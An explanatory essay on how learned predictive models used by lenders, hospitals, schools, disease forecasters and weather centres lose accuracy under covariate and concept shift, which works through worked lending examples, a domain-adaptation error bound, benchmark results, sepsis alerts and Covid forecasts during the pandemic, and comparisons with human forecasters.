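# Learned predictive models and institutional decisions when conditions change

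## Predictive models, institutional decisions and kinds of change

A learned predictive model is a rule that analysts fit to past data, instead of writing by hand, to predict an outcome. The rule takes the recorded features of a case (a borrower's income, a patient's blood pressure, last quarter's inflation) and returns a number, such as a probability of default or a forecast of next year's inflation. Central banks, hospitals, courts, schools and water agencies use such models to guide decisions. The models range from two-variable regressions to large neural networks, but all of them depend on past data, and the future that the decisions concern may be different. Distribution shift is the general term for any difference between the data analysts used to fit a model and the data the model receives in use.

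### Fitting a model to past cases

Take a lender with records of n past loans. For borrower i the lender holds the features x_i (here only whether the borrower's income was low or high) and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. To fit a model is to search a family of candidate rules f for the one with the smallest average error on those records:

average error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

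The loss function ℓ, often the squared difference between prediction and outcome, measures how wrong a prediction is. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the model with the lowest average loss on past data. Suppose 15 of 100 low earners defaulted. Predicting 15% for each of them gives a total squared error of 12.75, while predicting 10% or 20% gives 13.0. The prediction that minimises squared error for the group is its past default rate.

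Real models use hundreds or thousands of features, and a rule flexible enough to match every past case will also match chance patterns in the data. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, describes the usual remedy, which is to penalize rules whose predictions vary too much from sample to sample. Analysts choose the size of the penalty by setting aside part of the data, fitting rules with different penalties to the rest and checking which size gives the best predictions for the part they set aside.

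Testing a model on held-out data guards against noise but not against change, because the held-out data come from the same past as the training data. Kleinberg and colleagues build this assumption into their notation, in which the past cases and the new case all come from one distribution, G. According to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, most research that builds or applies predictive models makes the same assumption in both fitting and testing. A model can therefore pass every test on past data and still fail in its first month of use.

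### From prediction to decision to outcome

A prediction affects the person it concerns only when someone acts on it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from prediction to outcome. Features produce a risk score, and a threshold turns the score into a category such as "high risk". An official considers that category when making a decision, and the decision affects the outcome. The institution's policy determines who sees the score and which actions they may take. In lending, the features are a credit history, the decision covers approval and the interest rate, and the outcome is whether the borrower defaults within two years. In a hospital, a nurse is paged when a patient's sepsis score is high, and the patient benefits only if someone responds and provides useful care.

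Whether a good prediction helps therefore depends on the link between decision and outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with two toy problems, taking an umbrella and paying for a rain dance. Write a for the action, Y for the outcome and π(a, Y) for the payoff. The effect of a little more action on the payoff is

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the action's direct payoff, which depends on Y, so evaluating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂a, the effect of the action on the outcome, and requires causal knowledge. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because the umbrella has no effect on rain and the second term is zero. A rain dance is valuable only if it brings rain, so the first term is zero and the decision depends on the dance's effect on rain rather than on a forecast.

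Their serious example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. The surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so only patients who live long enough benefit, and predicting whether a patient will die within the year helps decide whether to operate. They also count a lender's judgement of creditworthiness as a prediction problem. That seems right for deciding whether to approve a loan, but it is less clear for setting the interest rate, because a higher rate raises the instalments, which may themselves push a borrower into default.

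In many public services, a forecast alone is less useful for choosing an action than it is when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) considers a case in which a good outcome requires two hidden conditions. In its college example, a student returns for a second year only if she has grasped the prerequisites and is not overworked at a paid job. Suppose a quarter of students lack the prerequisites and, independently, a quarter are overworked. Then 43.75% of students leave: 18.75% lack only the prerequisites, 18.75% are only overworked, and 6.25% have both problems.

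Even if the college had a perfect forecast of who will leave and could afford one remedy per student, the forecast would not show which remedy each student needs. Tutoring everyone on the list would retain 18.75 of every 43.75 students, or 43%, and financial aid would do no better. If a remedy costs more than 43% of what a retained student is worth to the college, a college with only this forecast should offer no remedies. A test that identifies students who lack only the prerequisites is a worse forecast of who will leave, wrong for a quarter of all students, but tutoring would retain every student it identifies. Liu and colleagues find that, in their model, predicting the outcome yields the best actions only where a single decisive action exists. They also assume that the planner already knows how each condition affects the outcome, but most real planners know less than this.

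Since 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the scores sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those labelled high-risk. To see whether the labels helped, they compared otherwise similar pupils just either side of the cut-off. The higher-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from -2% to 12%.

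The system may still be useful, because that interval includes a respectable benefit and a comparison at the cut-off doesn't measure the effect on pupils far from it. But ten years of accurate sorting did not produce a clear gain. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to help pupils based on their scores. They also argue that data on schools and districts alone would have been enough to identify a group at least as suitable for help, since five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They caution against applying this to places such as New York City.

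Accuracy is not necessary for a good decision either. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, describe a firm that sends an offer to a customer if the offer would raise the customer's chance of buying by at least 1%. Overestimating the effect on a customer who already meets that threshold does no harm, because the firm would send the offer anyway. The same holds for a lender that approves applicants whose predicted default rate is under 8%. If a group's true default rate is 7%, a prediction of 2% leads to the right approval, even though it is further from the truth than a prediction of 8.5%, which leads to a wrong refusal.

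### One lender, two kinds of change

Keep the 8% limit and the two income groups. Low earners default at 15% and high earners at 5%, and the fitted model predicts exactly that, so the lender refuses the first group and approves the second. Half the applicants come from each, which makes the average default rate among applicants 10%. (For refused applicants, this means the rate at which they would default if they got the loan.)

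Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases while similar cases still have the same outcomes on average. Suppose a competitor stops serving low earners, and their share of this lender's applicants rises from 50% to 80%. The average default rate among applicants rises to 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%. Each group's prediction is still right, and so is each decision. The lender now approves 20 applicants in 100 instead of 50, which may well hurt its business, but the loans it makes are no worse than before.

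Concept shift is a change in the relation between a case's features and its outcome. Suppose the old mix returns and a recession doubles both default rates. Nobody has refitted the model, so its predictions stay at 15% and 5%. Approved high earners now default at 10%, and the lender keeps approving them even though that rate is too high under its own limit.

| | When fitted | New mix | Recession, old mix |
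|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners among applicants | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Default rate, low earners | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Default rate, high earners | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Average default rate, all applicants | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Default rate, approved applicants | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Right decision on high earners | approve | approve | refuse |

The size of a prediction error is a poor measure of the harm it does. The prediction for low earners is now wrong by fifteen percentage points, but this does no harm because the lender would refuse them at either 15% or 30%. All the bad decisions come from the prediction for high earners, which is wrong by five points.

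The average default rate across all applicants is also a poor diagnostic, because it would reach the same 13% if the mix stayed at 50/50 and both groups' default rates rose by three tenths, to 19.5% and 6.5%. The default rate among approved applicants is more useful, but the lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Raji and colleagues call this problem "selective labels". A court that detains a defendant, for example, never finds out whether he would have appeared for trial. If low earners' default rate fell to 6%, this lender would keep refusing them, and its loan book would not show the mistake.

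Covariate shift does no damage here because the model uses income and predicts the default rate correctly for each group. A lender that never asked about income would predict a 10% default rate for everyone, but the actual rate would be 13% after the mix of incomes changed. In that lender's records, the relation between features and default would have changed, so the same event would count as concept shift. The kind of shift an institution faces therefore depends partly on what it has chosen to record.

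A model can also fail when its training data include few or no examples like the inputs it later receives. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. Only the inputs change, since what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same, but the training data contained no cartoons.

In credit scoring, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. But rising wages can also involve concept shift. If prices rise along with wages, a given income provides less financial security than before, so the relation between income and default changes too.

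Real changes often combine the two. *Robust Predictive Modeling* describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. In October 2012 the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, far more generous than any before it, and a different kind of customer arrived. Large email discounts, which had been associated with customers leaving, became associated with customers staying. The old model ranked the new customers about 7% less accurately. Because the outcome takes a year to observe, when the retailer built the model in September 2013, eleven months after the launch, it had no full-year outcomes for anyone who had joined since the promotion began.

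Concept shift is the harder of the two to withstand because, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states, no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between features and outcomes. Any protection has to rely on assumptions about which changes are likely.

### Breaks, regimes and the speed of change

Economists who work with series over time speak of a structural break, a lasting change in a model's true parameters at some date. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, uses a simple model for teaching:

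y_t = ρ y_{t−1} + μ_t + e_t

Each period's value is a fraction ρ of the last one, plus a constant μ and a random error e. While μ holds steady, the series averages μ/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5 and μ at 1, a series such as inflation averages 2%. If μ rises to 2, the average rises to 4%, and a forecaster who keeps the old parameters will predict each period's value one point too low on average. If the variance of e rises instead, the forecasts stay right on average, but their errors exceed the forecaster's stated margins more often than expected.

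A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the outcomes, such as a new policy, a war or a new climate. A structural break is a change in the parameters of a model of that process. A recession that doubles defaults for a year and then fades is a concept shift but not a regime change. A permanent reform of bankruptcy law that makes default cheaper for borrowers is a regime change, and it might alter who applies for loans as well as who repays them. In the first few months, a lender would struggle to tell a temporary change from a lasting one.

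The speed of a change matters separately from its kind. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each change a start and an end, which coincide when the change is abrupt. In a gradual change, old and new conditions coexist for a while and a growing share of cases comes from the new, as when the recession reaches one region and then the next. The framework uses a third term, incremental drift, for a relation that moves continuously, with no distinct before and after. If high earners' default rate rises from 5% by a tenth of a point a month, it reaches the lender's limit after thirty months, though no single month looks alarming. People commonly call both of these slow forms gradual drift. The boundary with abrupt change is partly a matter of choice, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) sets it with an explicit parameter, the longest duration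 that still counts as abrupt.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports that researchers define concept drift and related terms in different ways, and that some use "concept drift" for any distribution shift, including a change in the mix of cases that leaves every prediction correct. The difference between such a change and one that makes predictions wrong matters a great deal to an institution, because the first may call for new staffing and the second for a new model.

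An institution in the lender's position faces three questions. How badly do models fail when conditions change? What can the institution learn from a failure when its records cover only the cases it chose to act on and arrive a year late? Which institutional designs cope with a change that nobody predicted?

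## How much accuracy is lost when conditions change

There is an upper limit on how often a model can be wrong in a new setting, but one part of that limit is unknown until outcomes from the new setting arrive. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the limit for models that give yes-or-no answers, such as "will default" or "will repay". Call the old setting S and the new one T, and let h be any rule from the family the analyst searched. Then

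ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of cases that the rule gets wrong in the old and new settings. The distance d measures how far the inputs differ, ignoring outcomes. The last term, λ, belongs to whichever single rule in the family has the lowest combined error across both settings, and it equals that rule's error in S plus its error in T. (The full theorem adds a term for sampling error in the estimate of d, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

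Any two rules in the family disagree on some fraction of the cases in S and some fraction of the cases in T. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules. Analysts can approximate d without outcome data by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does little better than chance, d is small.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule, the one that defines λ. Whenever h is wrong about a new case, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so h's error in T is at most h*'s error in T plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in S by at most ½d. In S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors in S. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

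### Why the last term stays unknown

To see how the terms behave, suppose the lender from the previous section must now label each applicant "will default" or "will repay". Low earners default at a rate of 15% and high earners at 5%, so the lender makes the fewest errors by labeling everyone "will repay", which is wrong for 10% of applicants.

| | Low earners rise from 50% to 80% | Recession, old mix |
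|---|---|---|
| Old error | 10% | 10% |
| Half the distance between inputs | 30% | 0% |
| Error of the best joint rule, λ | 10% + 13% = 23% | 10% + 20% = 30% |
| Bound on the new error | 63% | 40% |
| Actual new error | 13% | 20% |

The bound is loose in both columns, and in the first it is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin toss. In the recession column, the new applicants look exactly like the old ones, so the distance is zero and comparing application forms would not reveal a problem. The whole change is in λ. One of the two error rates added together in λ is for the new setting, and nobody can calculate it without knowing who defaulted there. Until then, the lender can only assume that some rule in its family works well in both settings.

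A better algorithm can't remove the need for such an assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner that has outcomes for old cases but not for new ones. It proves that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift just because the distance between the old and new inputs is tiny, or just because λ is small.

One of their constructions can be applied to lending. Suppose every past borrower had an odd-numbered income and repaid, and every new applicant has an even-numbered income and will default. Both groups are spread evenly over the same range, so an income cut-off barely separates them and the distance between them is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no income is paired with two different outcomes. But an income cut-off that classified every past borrower correctly will be wrong about nearly all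 the new applicants.

With real borrowers, a lender reasonably believes that someone earning $40,001 resembles someone earning $40,002, but that belief comes from knowledge about people, not from the theorem. Every guarantee of accuracy in a new setting depends on a similar belief about what stays fixed. How much accuracy models lose in practice therefore has to be measured.

### Tests on later data and on new groups

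In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) fitted models to cases from before a cut-off date, then tested each model on held-out cases from the same period and on later cases. The figures below are percentages of correct answers under standard fitting, except for deaths in hospital. That figure is the percentage chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing would give 50.

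| Task | Same period | Later cases, average | Later cases, worst period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from US school yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 63.1 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 46.0 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 59.5 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 65.8 |
| News category, from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Research field, from paper titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |

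The average loss is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting figure. The paper's abstract gives 20%, which is hard to reconcile with this table. Yao and colleagues included only datasets that showed a substantial drop, so the table is evidence of how large losses can be, but not of how common they are. Their alternative training methods did not consistently beat standard fitting.

A model's age is an imperfect guide to its accuracy. In the hospital tasks, performance kept falling as the gap between the training years and the test cases grew. But the yearbook models, fitted to portraits from before 1970, did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, perhaps because some older styles had come back.

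Models can also lose accuracy over time when the data show no obvious disturbance. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) assembled 32 datasets on hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather in Basel, leaving out any with abrupt changes. They fitted four kinds of model to each, from a penalised linear regression to a neural network, and ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each simulation, they fitted the model to the year before a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days after that date. They then divided the later squared error by the squared error at the time of fitting, so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

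Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset. This figure doesn't measure the size of the decline, though it has often been taken as a law of model decay. The pairings are also far from independent, since 26 of the 32 datasets describe either American airports or the shares of large American companies.

How accuracy declines is more useful for an institution to know than the headline figure. In some cases errors rose slowly. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression fitted to the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the range of errors widened, which a manager who watched only the average would have missed.

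Institutions also use models built on one population to make predictions about another. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy on 15 tasks that use tables of recorded features, the kind of data most public agencies hold. The models were tested on new schools, regions, types of insurance or levels of poverty, not on a later period. Well-tuned standard models lost between 1.25 and 34.49 percentage points of accuracy. The largest loss was in predicting whether a pupil at an unfamiliar school would answer the next question correctly. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points in predicting repayment of home-equity loans for borrowers in a different risk band, but hardly fell in predicting income in a new region. The median loss was 5.1 points, though these tasks were again selected because they showed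 a gap.

Across those tasks, accuracy in the old setting and the change in how common the outcome is together account for 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new setting. Some of this is arithmetic, as in the recession example above, where the lender's error doubled simply because defaults doubled. The finding is also of limited use as a warning, because an institution learns how common an outcome has become only after the outcomes have occurred.

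Gardner and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy in the old setting tended to have higher accuracy in the new one, with a correlation of 0.81. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, give a reason to doubt that this holds generally, so the model that does best on an institution's past data may not remain its best choice. They examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that concept shift was the most prevalent kind. They argue that earlier benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift, and that findings about which methods perform well can fail under concept shift.

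The two papers disagree about what drives the losses. Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that a changed mix of inputs accounts for the part of the gap their two quantities don't explain, but they call this exploratory and didn't set out to separate the causes. Liu and colleagues did set out to study that question, so their answer deserves more weight for tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) offers a plausible mechanism, attributing the prevalence of concept shift in tables to missing variables and hidden confounders. People can agree on what a photograph shows wherever it was taken, but a row in a benefits database omits most of what determines whether the claimant finds work, just as the lender's data omitted income.

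### Models trained on many series

All of those tests concern models fitted to one task. Time-series foundation models, a newer kind, are neural networks that developers train on thousands of unrelated series, such as electricity loads, retail sales and traffic counts. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) contrasts them with the usual approach, in which an economist estimates a model on one country's inflation, output and interest rates. A foundation model takes the recent history of those series as input and forecasts them without re-estimating its parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

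A model trained on many time series might cope better with a break, because its training data may include similar breaks in other series. It also adjusts to recent observations automatically, since they are part of its input. It is difficult to test whether this helps. If the test series was in the training data, a good score may reflect memorization. Removing that series may not be enough, because French and German inflation figures for 2022, for example, reveal a lot about Dutch inflation in the same year. The review therefore puts central importance on using test data from after the end of training. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a paper on this kind of leakage, counts 22 such models presented at leading venues within a few years.

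The evidence so far does not suggest that training on many series removes the problem of shift. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that zero-shot accuracy depended heavily on how closely the statistical properties of the training collection matched those of the target series. Smaller models depend on familiar conditions in the same way. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in recent benchmarks, foundation models match other methods but do not outperform finely tuned models built for the task, and they do worse than statistical methods on irregular series. Its own comparison tests six models on newly collected data that they cannot have seen.

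A model that matches a tuned model without any fitting helps an agency with few analysts or little historical data. Whether it stays accurate through a regime change needs a separate test. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) comes closer to such a test by freezing the models and having them forecast values that do not exist yet, which makes leakage impossible. It also runs simple methods, such as repeating last season's value, for comparison. But its reported evaluation covers at most a month, and few regime changes occur in any given month.

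### Sepsis alerts in the first Covid wave

When conditions change, hospital staff first notice a change in their workload, which accuracy benchmarks don't measure. The Epic Sepsis Model scores inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid admission, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because nurses said they were getting too many.

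Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' reports against alert counts. They aligned the records of 24 hospitals in four health systems by the date of each one's first Covid case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
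| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients who set off alerts rose partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who stayed away were healthier than those who remained. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%, or 953 alerts among 6,634 patients. The remaining rise to 21% came from 410 additional alerts a day, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. Two weeks later, the daily total had passed 1,500 alerts.

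Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the numbers are consistent with two explanations. The wards may have held more dangerously ill patients, in which case the model was working as intended under covariate shift. Or Covid may have caused the fevers and fast breathing that the model associated with sepsis in patients who did not have it, which would be concept shift. The first explanation can't be ruled out, because more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

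The distinction may not have mattered much to the nurses, because even correct alerts take time to answer when staff are short. Wong and colleagues also point out that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and that response may be wrong for a virus. Michigan could act quickly because it had a daily count of alerts. Studying the model's accuracy would have required clinicians to review charts during the emergency.

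### Covid case forecasts when trends turned

The pandemic also produced a large test of forecasts published before anyone knew the outcome. From July 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked with a Forecast Hub that collected weekly predictions of reported cases from universities, companies and government laboratories. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of these predictions, made for one to four weeks ahead. The baseline forecast was that weekly cases would stay at the last week's level for the next four weeks, with a margin of uncertainty based on the past errors of that method.

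Seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 teams beat it for the country as a whole. According to the paper's abstract, most forecasts beat it, which does not fit those counts. The successful forecasts included the Hub's own ensemble, the median of all the teams' submissions, which did better than nearly every team that contributed to it.

The scoring explains much of why a forecast of "no change" could beat epidemiological models during an epidemic. Each team submitted ranges as well as central predictions. The score for a 95% range is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If a team predicts 900 to 1,100 cases and 1,200 occur, its score is 200 + 40 × 100 = 4,200. A no-change forecast with a range of 600 to 1,400 scores 800. The second forecast is vaguer, but a health department that used the first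 to plan beds would have been more badly misled.

Most teams were overconfident. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95 times in 100, but for some teams it did so as few as 23 times. No team's 50% range contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. The ranges performed worst in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges. Teams generally predicted too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. They most often forecast an increase for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

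That last pattern suggests that the models kept projecting the recent trend after it had ended. The growth of an epidemic depends on how people behave and on which variant is spreading, and both changed repeatedly. Only three of the 26 models in the evaluation assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. The last case forecasts that the CDC published were ensemble forecasts posted in December 2021, as Omicron arrived. In most places, the outcome fell outside their 95% ranges at every horizon.

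Case counts were unusually hard to forecast because reporting rules changed, home tests went unrecorded, and ordinary surveillance data contained no reliable earlier signal. Forecasts of deaths did better, with most teams beating the baseline, probably because reported cases rise some weeks before deaths do. The main results held when Lopez and colleagues excluded weeks in which the authorities had revised the data or the counts were outliers, so bad data alone doesn't explain the failures at turning points.

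### Weather forecasting

Weather is the strongest case for learned models. Physics-based forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change. Instead of using these equations, developers train a learned model on decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The model repeats this step to forecast several days ahead.

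*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (February 2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than the physics-based models that forecasting centres relied on heavily at the time. It did worse on tracks with a sudden turn, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Sudden turns are rare, so the model had few examples to learn from.

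*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three learned models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 178 tropical cyclones. Each learned model produces many possible futures instead of a single forecast, which gives a measure of uncertainty. Forecasts score better when they place more probability close to what happened. The two learned models in operational form scored better than the physics-based ensemble, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

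A severe storm may still resemble those a model has learned from, because decades of records contain many destructive cyclones. An event beyond anything in the training data is a harder test. Researchers sometimes call such an event a "gray swan" when it is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for cyclones in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The title of a paper by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), states that physics-based models outperform learned ones on record-breaking extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* says that both papers exposed substantial shortcomings and raise concern that learned models succeed only in conditions their training data represent well.

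The good results on 178 cyclones are compatible with the poor results on records, because a storm can do great damage without falling outside the range of past data, as a record does. A forecasting centre needs to handle both kinds of event, and success on one is not evidence about the other. The cyclone evaluation also gives slight evidence that early training data can still affect a model after further training. Developers had trained the operational models further on the starting states of the European Centre's high-resolution forecasts, but the models still produced a distribution of storm intensities similar to that in the older reconstruction used for their initial training.

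The Ben-David bound applies to weather forecasting only by analogy, since the theorem covers yes-or-no predictions. In that analogy, λ is probably small, because air obeys the same equations this year as in 1980, and one good rule for predicting tomorrow's atmosphere from today's should work in both years. The distance between inputs can still be large when the atmosphere enters a state nobody has recorded, and the failures appear in those states. A warming climate will probably bring more of them, so this weakness may matter more even though the physics stays the same.

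Social settings have no equivalent of the physical equations used to forecast weather. When a law changes, a competitor withdraws or a new variant spreads, the relation between recorded features and outcomes changes too. The data are also less complete. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure much of what determines the next few days' weather, whereas a lender has an applicant's income and credit history, neither of which shows the job loss that will later cause a default.

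Weather forecasters also learn about their errors quickly. A centre that issues a ten-day forecast every day has the first outcomes the next morning and the full set within ten days, even for forecasts nobody acted on. The online retailer in the previous section had to wait a year for its outcomes, and the lender gets none for the applicants it refuses. If a centre's learned model starts to fail, forecasters can also compare it with a physics-based forecast of the same storm. Michigan's hospital had no second model of that kind for Covid patients in April 2020, so it relied on nurses' complaints and a count of alerts.

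## How people, simple rules and language models fare under the same changes

When a model fails after a change, the experts or simple rule an institution might go back to face the same change. A loan officer who has worked only in calm years has no experience of lending in a recession, just as a model trained on those years has no data from one. The model's loss of accuracy is a reason to replace it only if the alternative would have done better on the same cases with the same information.

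The simplest rules still depend on an assumption about change. Suppose high earners defaulted at 5% for nine years and at 10% in the tenth, during a recession. A rule that repeats last year's value predicts 10% for year eleven, and a rule that uses the historical average predicts 5.5%. If the recession continues and the rate stays at 10%, the first rule is right and the second is 4.5 points too low. If the recession ends and the rate returns to 5%, the first is 5 points too high and the second is half a point too high. Neither rule uses any information about whether the recession will continue. A person might have such information, which is the best reason to expect human judgement to help.

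### The "counter-to-data" argument

Felin and Sako argue for human judgement in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column in Communications of the ACM. They see no way for a model to predict well beyond past data, because its outputs are a function of that data. People, they argue, can reason "counter-to-data" by disputing what the evidence means, even when it looks conclusive, or by forming a hypothesis that the evidence doesn't yet support and running an experiment to produce new evidence.

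Felin and Sako's main example is Airbnb. In the mid-2000s, investors and lodging experts saw no evidence that travellers would stay in strangers' homes. The founders had a causal theory that a lack of trust was the obstacle and that something like a ratings system could remove it. They built the platform, and its use supplied the missing data. Felin and Sako accept that models do better where problems recur and data are plentiful, but they claim that people do better where data are sparse, disputed or not yet available.

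Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. It includes puzzles that language models failed in 2024, such as the ARC set of abstract reasoning tasks, on which later models have improved greatly. The main argument doesn't depend on these puzzles, though.

A larger difficulty is that Airbnb's founders were experimenting rather than forecasting. Their actions changed the outcome, whereas someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to predict the rain. Airbnb was also chosen as an example because it succeeded, and without a count of the founders who ignored the evidence and failed, it can't show how often ignoring the evidence works. The point about experiments still seems right. A lender could approve a few low earners it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, which would reveal a change that doesn't show up in its existing loans. But experiments take time, and a hospital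 planning next week's beds needs a forecast now.

The other half of the argument is that people read the existing evidence better when the past is a poor guide. This is easier to test because there are records of what people predicted.

### Records of human forecasts

In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) asked 86 teams of researchers to forecast up to twelve monthly measures of American society from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures included life satisfaction, support for each political party and racial bias. Every team received the same 39 months of past data. The study compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and those from three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

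The researchers were significantly more accurate than all three rules on one measure out of twelve. They did better than the public on four measures, but the overall difference was not significant. In a second round that November, with six more months of data, 120 teams beat all three rules on five measures. Beating all three is a demanding test, since nobody knew in advance which rule would do best. The researchers did better than the average of the three rules on three measures in the first round and seven in the second.

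In the first round, errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. Many measures had moved sharply away from their past values when the pandemic began and later started to return. Among people who took part in both rounds, the average error for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.54 in the first round to 1.99 in the second. (On this scale, 1 is the average error from repeating the previous month's value in the historical data.) Teams that revised their earlier forecasts did no better than teams that joined in November, so the improvement probably came from new data rather than practice.

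About half the teams built no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition. They were less accurate than the teams that used the data, and were not significantly better on any measure. In the first round, they also did no better than the public. These results count against the idea that people forecast better by setting the data aside, at least for these measures. They provide no evidence about experiments, because the teams could not run any.

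Expertise can still help. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to forecast the pandemic's impact by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were more accurate than even the more numerate laypeople, and the ranges they gave were more reliable, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic's eventual size.

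Economists have a much longer forecasting record. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared the average private-sector growth forecast with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, counting any year in which a country's output fell as a recession.

| | Forecast in April of the year before | Forecast in October of the same year |
|---|---|---|
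| Recessions forecast, out of 153 | 5 | 118 |
| False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | 8 | 33 |
| All years classified correctly | 88.1% | 94.8% |

A rule of never predicting a recession would have been right in 88.3% of years, slightly more often than the economists were in April of the year before. The rule is useless because it never gives a warning, but the economists gave hardly any warnings that early either.

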